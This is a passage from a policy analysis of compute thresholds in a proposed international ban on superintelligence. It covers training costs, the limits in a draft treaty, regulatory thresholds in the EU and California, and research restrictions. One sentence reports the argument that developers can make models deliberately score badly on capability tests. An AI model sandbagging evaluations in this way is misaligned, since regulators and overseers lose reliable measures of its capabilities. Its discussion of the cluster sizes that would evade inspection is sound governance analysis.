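The costs given so far cover only one successful training run. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, compared the cost of final runs with companies' total spending on research and development compute, which also covers experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so the total was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs.

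If a newcomer had to pay the same multiple, a total budget of $1 million would leave only $100,000 to $230,000 for the final run. That would add 1.1 to 1.7 years to the wait at *a* = 3 and 0.6 to 0.9 years at *a* = 10.

A newcomer might spend much less, since it only needs to repeat one result and can skip ideas that others have found not to work. If so, companies behind the frontier should be able to spend a larger share on final runs. In Denain and Wu's data, MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Three companies are too few to settle the question. The multiple probably shrinks a lot when a complete open recipe exists and hardly at all when the newcomer has to find the method itself.

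Failed runs add delay in the same way. A group whose attempts succeed one time in three needs three times the money on average, which adds about ten months at *a* = 3 and five at *a* = 10.

The cost of post-training is easy to underestimate. In trial-and-error training, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu therefore assume that chips run at a much lower share of their peak speed during this stage. Each operation in it can cost several times as much as one in pre-training. If a model relies heavily on this kind of training, a first cost calculated from total FLOP at pre-training speeds will be too low.

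Salaries are different because they don't fall as algorithms improve. Ten researchers at the pay that Epoch AI reports for junior staff at DeepSeek would cost $1 million to $2 million a year, more than the whole of the smaller budgets in the table. Fixed costs like these come off the budget before the group rents any chips:

*t* = ln(first cost ÷ (budget − fixed costs)) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

With a budget of $1 million and fixed costs of $700,000, the wait is 4.3 years at *a* = 3 and 2.3 years at *a* = 10. A group whose fixed costs exceed its budget can never afford the project, however cheap the training run becomes. Fixed costs therefore protect against groups that would have to hire, but only weakly against states, which already employ capable people, or volunteers who believe in the cause.

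The need for data may also stay fixed as compute gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues' model holds only for an actor with enough training data, and an actor can't get unpublished laboratory results by renting more compute. Other capabilities now need far less data than they once did. Tucker and colleagues mention a system that could make deepfakes of a person from as few as 32 frames of video, and they attribute much of the danger of deepfakes to how little data is needed to make them.

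### The cost of running the model

A group also has to run what it has trained. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of this has changed. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then fitted a regression:

log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + *b*₁ × log-odds of score + *b*₂ × date

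The coefficient *b*₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on the GPQA-Diamond science questions and on a practice version of the AIME competition.

Part of that fall is cheaper hardware, and part is companies cutting their margins. To isolate the technical part, the team looked at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so competition should keep their prices near cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining fall of about 3× a year to algorithms. This is well below the 10× used in the table for training, but it measures the fall in the cost of running a model, not training one. A developer can spend more on training a small model so that it will be cheap to run.

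Rates varied widely around the average. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31× a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7× for the lowest. Including models that were not the best value of their day roughly halved the overall rate of decline. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the team had only 21 prices and couldn't rule out that prices hadn't fallen.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices per token fell much faster, by 9× to 900× a year depending on the benchmark and score, and by 40× a year for matching GPT-4 on science questions. But newer models, especially reasoning models, often use far more tokens to answer the same question, so the fall in price per token overstates the saving. The later study is the better guide to what a user pays to complete a task.

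Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×, so chips have become better suited to running agents. But higher rental prices will have offset some of the benefit for anyone who rents chips.

Running costs are unlikely to stop a group that trains its own model on a very small budget. At $3 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, $10,000 buys about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP on H100s, enough to train a model with 2 billion parameters on roughly 400 billion tokens. A model that size runs on an ordinary gaming card. Running costs are the main obstacle for a group that downloads a very large model instead. Renting the three servers needed for Kimi K3.1 Pro would use up $10,000 in less than six days.

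High running costs also limit how far a group can compensate for a small training budget by letting the model reason longer. Gundlach, Lynch and their co-authors found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen over time, because the newest models are larger and generate more text, and that some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. An attacker who needs only one success can pay that much, but running thousands of attacks at once requires a budget closer to a company's.

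### How many organisations have each budget

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, or 32,000 chips running for three months. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But ownership is a poor guide to who can train a model, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at that date, Anthropic at least a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

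Released models give a more direct count. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the run in the example. They came from about a dozen developers, including France's Mistral AI, China's Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Not all of these developers could pay for a run ten times larger. Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million on all their research compute in a year, so a $100 million run would have taken about half of Z.ai's budget and most of MiniMax's. A reasonable guess is that ten to twenty organisations have a $100 million budget, and any rich state could join them.

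The number of developers able to train above a given compute threshold is growing even without better algorithms, because budgets are rising. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Both papers count models rather than developers, and one developer may train several.

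Far more organisations can raise $1 million, which rents about 150 H100s for three months at $3 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's 2025 report counted at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, an amount that costs $120,000 to $560,000 on Denain and Wu's assumptions. If each developer made about three of them, as in the list of the largest models, roughly a hundred developers had already published a model that large. This is a minimum for the number that could pay for one, because it leaves out secret models and everyone who had the money but no reason to train a model. Universities, medium-sized companies, wealthy individuals and larger criminal groups could all raise the money, so the true number is probably in the thousands.

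The supply of chips would not hold back developers with smaller budgets. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and owners outside the largest five held nearly six million of those. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 systems built since 2019, each of which started up with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 that minimum was about 2,000 H100s, over ten times what a $1 million run needs. The list covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and about three-quarters of the listed performance is in the United States.

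Ownership data don't help at a budget of $10,000, because that is enough to rent a server with eight H100s for 17 days. Millions of people can afford this. Most of them lack the skill to use the server, and the number who have that skill depends on what others have published.

The data also miss some of the chips that matter most to a ban. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China and assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to unnamed "other" customers. These gaps make the count uncertain, but the number of organisations able to afford the capability in the example would grow from ten or twenty to at least a hundred, and more likely thousands, by the time a $1 million budget is enough. The required budget falls to that level in about two and a half years at *a* = 10 if the newcomers have to pay for their own experiments, and in four and a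 half to five years at *a* = 3.

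## Lowering compute limits to keep a capability out of reach

A treaty body can respond to a falling *C* by lowering its compute limits at the same rate. The most detailed proposal for a ban, the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, so probably thousands of organisations could already afford one.

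### The limits in the draft agreement

| Limit | Starting value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a model with more than this |
| Post-training limit | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may add more training than this to a model that predates the agreement |
| Monitoring limit | 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval for any run above this |
| Cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep larger clusters at declared sites, open to inspection |

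An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, whatever chips supply it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or work together over a network. Before training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must show the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. People may keep using models that existed before the agreement, however large.

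### The reasons for these numbers

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so Scher and colleagues couldn't derive the training limit from *C*. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that setting the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with that much compute, using the methods and data available when the agreement starts. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the limit should be low.

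The drafters instead based the limit on existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they didn't consider models of that size dangerous in the relevant sense. Setting the limit slightly lower would leave some room for methods to improve, including during the one or two years they expected to pass before the agreement took effect.

A threefold gap closes in a year if *C* falls 3× a year, and in less than six months if it falls 10×. The draft came out thirteen months ago. To permit only what 10²⁴ FLOP permitted then, the training limit would now have to be about 3 × 10²³ FLOP if *C* falls 3× a year, or 8 × 10²² if it falls 10×. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which may have taken only slightly more compute than the draft allows, scored twice as high on the Intelligence Index as DeepSeek's best model of autumn 2025.

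The post-training limit exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues don't think a treaty could stop people from using these models, but it could stop them from making large changes. However, DeepSeek's final reasoning training for R1 took about 9 × 10²² FLOP even if the chips ran at 60% of peak speed, which is below the limit of 10²³ FLOP. A developer could therefore lawfully turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model on that scale if the inspectors approved.

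The cluster limit supports the training limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Running at half of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would take about a week to reach the monitoring limit, long enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone outside the declared sites could still break the ban with a cluster this small, but the run would have to be longer than any developer has attempted.

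The two-year figure holds only if inspectors find every larger cluster. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect finding a cluster to be quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters reliably at the 16-chip limit. On the same assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and one with 1,000 would take less than 12 days. The draft's protection against a secret run therefore depends on the smallest cluster inspectors can find, which may be much larger than 16 chips.

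### How fast the limits would have to fall

To keep the same capability out of reach, each limit has to fall as fast as *C* does. If *a* is again the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, then

limit after *t* years = starting limit ÷ *a*ᵗ

and the time until a limit needs a cut of a given size is

*t* = ln(size of the cut) ÷ ln(*a*)

The table gives this time in years. Its third row assumes a top gaming card is about a fifth as fast as an H100.

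| Cut | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster limit from 16 H100s to 8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Cluster limit from 16 H100s to 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cluster limit from 16 H100s to one gaming card | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Anson Ho's 80% interval for *a* is 2× to 50×. The cluster limit falls to a single H100 in four years if *a* is 2×, and in less than nine months if it is 50×.

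The cluster limit has to fall along with the training limit, or small clusters can soon exceed the training limit unobserved. Suppose the treaty body cuts the training limit tenfold each year but leaves the cluster limit at 16 chips. After one year, an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could reach the training limit in 73 days, and after two years, in about a week.

The monitoring limit would fall too. By the time the training limit is 10²² FLOP, the monitoring limit would be 10²⁰ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to attend and sign for runs that one researcher could complete on a single H100 in 28 hours.

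The formula leaves out price-performance because the treaty measures compute in operations rather than dollars. But cheaper chips let more people own a cluster just under the limit, and faster gaming cards would make the date in the third row of the table earlier.

In practice, the decline would be less smooth. *C* will probably fall more slowly as it nears the amount of compute small clusters can supply, and the draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow it further. A single discovery could also require a large, sudden cut in the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would require the treaty body to cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to two, possibly with little warning.

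### What each cut costs

Inspectors would have to watch more sites, and each would be harder to find. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the start. The draft gives each country 120 days to register its clusters and requires an updated register every 90 days. If the compute needed to reproduce a capability fell 10× a year, the correct cluster limit would fall by 43% between updates, so each register would be out of date by the time the next was due.

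The first cuts would mostly affect companies and universities. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters could move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. That seems reasonable for a company with 12 H100s. A limit of one H100 would affect anyone who owns about $31,000 worth of chips, including many people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. The draft counts any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI, whatever the owner uses them for, so the limit could cover chips used for engineering simulations or film rendering.

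Lower limits would also forbid useful AI. By 2025, perhaps a hundred developers had released a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and a training limit at that level would prevent all of them from training another that large. The technical body could grant more exemptions for medicine and similar uses, but inspectors would have to check that each exempt project stayed within its purpose.

The limits would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these, and think it would be wrong to try. Training spread over many small sites adds to the pressure to lower the limits, because it lets smaller clusters take part in larger runs.

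Monitoring built into chips might make small clusters easier to watch. Scher and colleagues expect a version that could withstand covert tampering by states to take two to five years to develop. Fitting it to existing chips might take another one or two years, provided inspectors already knew where those chips were. If the cluster limit falls by a factor of 3 each year, it reaches one H100 after two and a half years, so the technology might arrive only slightly late. If the limit falls by a factor of 10 each year, the technology would probably arrive after the limit had reached gaming cards.

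Lowering the training limit at declared sites is much easier, because inspectors are already there and can enforce a limit of 10²² FLOP about as well as one of 10²⁴. The drawback is that people have to give up some lawful training. A treaty body could therefore keep tightening the rules for large data centres long after it had lost track of small clusters, but this would not stop a secret project once *C* had fallen to what those clusters could supply.

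### Thresholds already in law

No compute threshold now in force prohibits training a model. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can also argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

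California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no standards for the plan's contents and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

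The EU and California change their thresholds in different ways. Under the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 51*, the Commission can amend the EU figure by delegated act, without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), but the legislature has to adopt them. The US executive order of October 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its threshold of 10²⁶ regularly. President Trump revoked the whole order less than 15 months later, as Pistillo and colleagues note, so a threshold that one official can change quickly may also be short-lived.

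The European Commission has been slow to update the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in July 2025 that the Commission was planning an update and would brief member states that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) still listed a review of the threshold among the year's tasks. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still contained the same figure, more than two and a half years after EU negotiators agreed on the Act. To keep a fixed capability banned over that time, a compute limit would have had to fall about 17-fold if the compute needed to reproduce the capability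 fell 3× a year, or 400-fold if it fell 10× a year.

Most of the pressure on the Commission was also to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies. Independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also called for an increase, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). California included its yearly review partly because legislators expected growing computing power to bring more companies under the law than they intended.

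These requests make sense for a law meant to cover only the leading models. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise regulators to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but not to track a particular level of capability over time, because improving algorithms make that increasingly difficult. A possession ban has to track a fixed capability. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about 4× a year, so a threshold that follows the leading models should rise about 16-fold in two years. In the same time, a ban's limit would have to fall 9-fold if the compute needed to reproduce the capability falls 3× a year, or 100-fold if it falls 10× a year.

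Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma for regulators as algorithms improve. Smaller training runs become risky, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. But more small companies can also train such models, which is a reason to raise the threshold and spare them the paperwork. A regulator that only requires reports can compromise by accepting a little more risk, but a treaty body that raised its limit to spare small companies would permit the capability it is supposed to ban.

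### Whether compute is a good enough measure

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer.

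Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, and they think the main alternatives would be worse in that role, partly because developers can deliberately make their models score badly on capability tests. They also expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

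This is a good defence of the EU's threshold but a weak defence of the draft agreement, which forbids the run outright. Heim and Koessler also say that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. The draft has the strictest requirement, a ban, but its threshold is a tenth of the EU's.

MIRI defends its own use of compute by arguing that a dangerous system might be impossible to contain once it exists. It also expects compute to track capability better under its draft agreement than it does now, because the restrictions on research would slow changes in methods. If those restrictions failed, Hooker's objection would apply fully to the draft.

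The part of the objection about inference is harder to answer. In 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations, and suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten. Even if nothing else used up this margin, it would last about two years if the compute needed to reproduce a capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, and one year if it fell by a factor of 10.

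Heim's view of the evidence has since shifted somewhat. A 2025 study he co-wrote with Erben and Negele states that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because of models that reason at length before answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of this kind, and notes that the extra training that teaches a model to use it can take little compute.

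The draft covers that extra training but not the reasoning itself. A limit on inference would be much harder to enforce because it would have to regulate how people use lawful models. Barnett expects that dangerous amounts of inference might still need a large cluster, in which case inspectors at declared sites could watch for it. This is plausible for a capability that needs many copies of a model running for weeks, but less plausible for one that needs only a single long attempt.

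In principle, a treaty could avoid repeated cuts by setting its limit in effective compute, which is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The limit would stay fixed while the permitted number of operations fell automatically as methods improved. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now. Researchers disagree about which performance measure to use, the result is known only after training, and checking it may require a company's secrets. Inspectors would need to know each run's efficiency in advance, and that same unknown makes *C* hard to estimate.

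### Who would decide on a cut

Under the draft, the technical body proposes changes to the limits. Its director-general can impose an urgent change immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.

The emergency power is useful after a sudden breakthrough, when waiting for negotiations could be dangerous. It doesn't help much with steady progress, because *C* falls only about 17% in 30 days at a rate of 10× a year, and the cuts have to be permanent. Either state could therefore stop the tightening by withholding its agreement, without breaking or leaving the treaty, and the old limit would remain while *C* kept falling.

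The two governments could also disagree in good faith. Today's estimates of *a* rely on a steady supply of new models, but the ban would make it illegal to train new ones at the frontier. Scher and colleagues hope that tests of models trained between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would keep the technical body somewhat informed. But developers may train those models only with approved methods, so the tests would reveal little about what a secret project could do with better methods. Inspectors might learn of a new method from a whistleblower or a rejected application without knowing how much compute it saves at scale.

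The technical body could employ its own researchers to find the least compute needed to match an old model such as DeepSeek-V3. That would measure *a*, though not *C* for a superintelligence. The research would also produce the most efficient training recipes in the world, which the body would have to keep secret.

A schedule agreed in advance would make the veto less of a problem. Heim and Koessler mention thresholds that move automatically under a fixed rule, although in their examples the thresholds rise as the largest models grow. A ban could instead cut its limits by a set factor every year unless both powers agreed to stop. A government that wanted to block a cut would then have to persuade its rival.

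The schedule may use the wrong rate. If it assumes that *C* falls 3× a year and *C* actually falls 10×, the limits are 37 times too high after three years. If it assumes 10× and *C* falls 3×, they are 37 times too low, and the treaty forbids much harmless computing. The technical body could correct the rate as evidence came in, but each correction would need the kind of agreement that the schedule was meant to make unnecessary. Even so, a schedule seems better than negotiating each cut separately, because under the draft a disagreement always leaves the looser limit in place.

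States probably would not accept limits that only ever tighten. They have accepted deep cuts before, and Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, while the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. But those governments knew the final number when they signed. A government that joined this ban would agree to a series of cuts with no known end, and each cut would bring a rival's inspectors to more and smaller sites.

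Some of those sites would be military. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, though they might if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. However, the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests still allowed underground ones because they were difficult to detect. A compute treaty might likewise stop lowering its limit at the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably find.

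## Restricting the research that lowers the cost

If a treaty body can't keep lowering its compute limits for ever, it can still try to slow the fall in *C*, the least compute that reaches the banned capability. That means restricting some of the research behind it. Let *s* be the speed of progress under the restrictions, as a fraction of its earlier speed. The compute needed then falls by a factor of *a*ˢ each year instead of *a*, and

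time until a limit needs a cut of a given size = ln(size of the cut) ÷ (*s* × ln(*a*))

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The table shows how many years would pass before that limit had to fall to one H100.

| Speed of progress | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Half | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
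| A tenth | 25 | 12 | 9 |

Halving the speed of progress gains one to two and a half years. Cutting it to a tenth gains at least eight years, so most of the benefit requires restrictions that work very well.

### The argument for banning some research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a ban on superintelligence can't last without it. Steady progress alone would eventually make home computers powerful enough for dangerous AI. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer equaled nearly two years of ordinary progress at 3× a year, and inspectors could not prepare for another jump like it. Scher and colleagues worry most about a discovery that gets far more out of inference or fine-tuning, because their limits on training would do little to restrict its use.

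They also want the ban to cover alternatives to deep learning (the use of large neural networks that learn from data), such as copying the wiring of real brains or returning to hand-written logical rules. If one of these worked, it would probably need much less compute, and limits designed for today's methods would be useless. They argue that far more efficient methods exist, since people learn from much less data than AI models do.

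The argument from steady progress is the strongest, because researchers have measured that progress many times. The human brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it. A ban that covers every approach also restricts many more people than one that covers only the training of large language models.

### What the draft would prohibit

The draft restricts research on four topics:

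- better ways to train general-purpose AI systems
- ways to spread training over many sites or avoid the compute limits
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

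Each government would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Anyone who discovered a banned method by accident could report it through a secure channel. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could ignore confidentiality agreements and claim asylum with their families.

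Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes 28 measures governments could use. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies inspectors already know about, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not have to see the company's trade secrets.

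The list of approved training methods would connect the research ban to the compute limits. If inspectors at a declared site found an unfamiliar method in a developer's code, they would have evidence that someone had done banned research. A group could still invent a better method in secret, but it couldn't use that method on the large clusters where the method would be most valuable. This check would not catch a group that also trains its models in secret. Companies would also have to show inspectors their unpublished methods when the agreement began, so that inspectors could tell which methods were developed later.

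Relatively few people do the research that lowers the cost. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors to technical reports from six leading developers, then raised the figure to 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge. Governments could probably keep track of 5,000 people, but others could learn the same skills.

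Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level once the work became illegal, mainly because most researchers obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, even a fall to 10% would give the bottom row of the table. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing 90% of them might slow progress by less than 90%. If speed varied with the square root of effort, for example, a tenth of the effort would leave about a third of the speed. At *a* = 10, the cluster limit would then have to fall to one H100 after about four years instead of 12.

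### Miotti's draft of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed a ban with the same starting limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's first article defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that reduces the compute, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. The later articles neither forbid such improvements nor use the term. Under Article III, the parties instead recognise that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and must meet at least once a year to review the limit.

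Miotti's draft therefore does not restrict research and relies entirely on lowering the limits. That avoids a hard argument about scientific freedom, but *C* could fall threefold or tenfold between meetings, and each cut to the limits would need agreement. The definition would also be a poor basis for a research ban because, taken literally, it covers a better program for reading X-rays. Scher and colleagues restrict only work that advances general-purpose systems or helps people evade the treaty.

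### Whether compute limits would slow research anyway

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a compute limit might slow the fall in *C* without any ban on research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) checked how much difference such a limit would have made in the past. He listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those that Meta and DeepSeek had carried over from earlier models. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it.

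He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips at once but very little total computation. ZeRO, a technique for dividing a model's training among many chips, needed the speed of about 50 H100s, but only briefly. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop on a machine with eight P100s, an NVIDIA chip from 2016. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the original paper in about three and a half hours. The draft agreement leaves clusters of sixteen H100s unmonitored, so researchers could have developed at least half of these innovations without an inspector seeing the experiments.

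These figures leave out failed experiments, most of the later tests at larger scale, post-training, and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would waste less compute and could run their chips for longer. Barnett notes that even doubling the cap would change the share of permitted innovations only slightly, so moderate errors in the estimates don't matter much.

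A cap might have more effect on future research. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5× a year. If that growth continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical hardware would equal about 1,000 H100s. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more. Barnett found that total operations rose with the amount of hardware available. He thinks scarcity could push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and work well in small models, and those methods would help a hidden project most.

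*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of innovation would survive a cap. It distinguishes scale-dependent methods, which it calls compute-dependent, from compute-independent methods, which help at any size. From published results, it estimates that two compute-dependent methods, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, reduced compute needs by 20–50× and 7–11× respectively. The compute-independent methods it studied each gave a reduction of less than 2×.

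They then trained two small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each, with and without several of these methods. They measured each method's gain as

gain = steps the baseline needed ÷ steps the new method needed to reach the same error

| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
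| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, rotary position embeddings help a model keep track of word order, and FlashAttention makes better use of a chip's memory. The other two methods simplify how the model relates each token to the others. A researcher who tried those two only on the smaller model would probably have given up on them.

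Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but not stop it. Their experiments support this only loosely. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so much of it may disappear at larger scales. In the larger model, the last two methods also ended with a lower error than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1.

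Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about caps. They infer that limits on compute would make efficiency gains harder to discover as well as to use, and might slow progress substantially, because the largest savings in their study grow with compute. The Transformer fits this argument poorly, since its inventors could see its advantages in small experiments. The correction to the balance between model size and training data fits better. Forethought notes that the old and new rules for setting that balance give about the same results at 10²⁰ FLOP, so a researcher limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to switch.

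A cap would therefore still allow many discoveries but make it harder to tell which ones matter at scale. Scher reports that people in the industry say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. A hidden project with one chance at a large training run would have to risk that run on methods it had tested only on small models.

Forethought estimates progress at 1.9× a year for a fixed small run and 3.5× a year for growing runs, which suggests that holding compute constant would roughly halve the speed of progress. The middle row of the table is therefore a reasonable guess for a compute cap without a research ban. Progress could be slower, since most of the gain at small scale came from the single switch to the Transformer, or faster if post-training methods keep improving on small clusters.

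Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training reduces the need for a research ban. By the same logic, research restrictions would work badly if training runs kept growing. The proposal *AI 2040* would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. At such scales, even a badly built version of a good method can outperform the old one by so much that researchers would easily notice the improvement.

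### Finding research that leaves little trace

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because a state could use them to run experiments and then train a model with the results. A company such as OpenAI is much easier to check, since inspectors know where it is and who works there.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not open their classified programmes to rivals. A government with no secret programme would also struggle to prove that it had none. There are few top researchers, so other countries might detect a secret programme by noticing that several of them had disappeared from public life.

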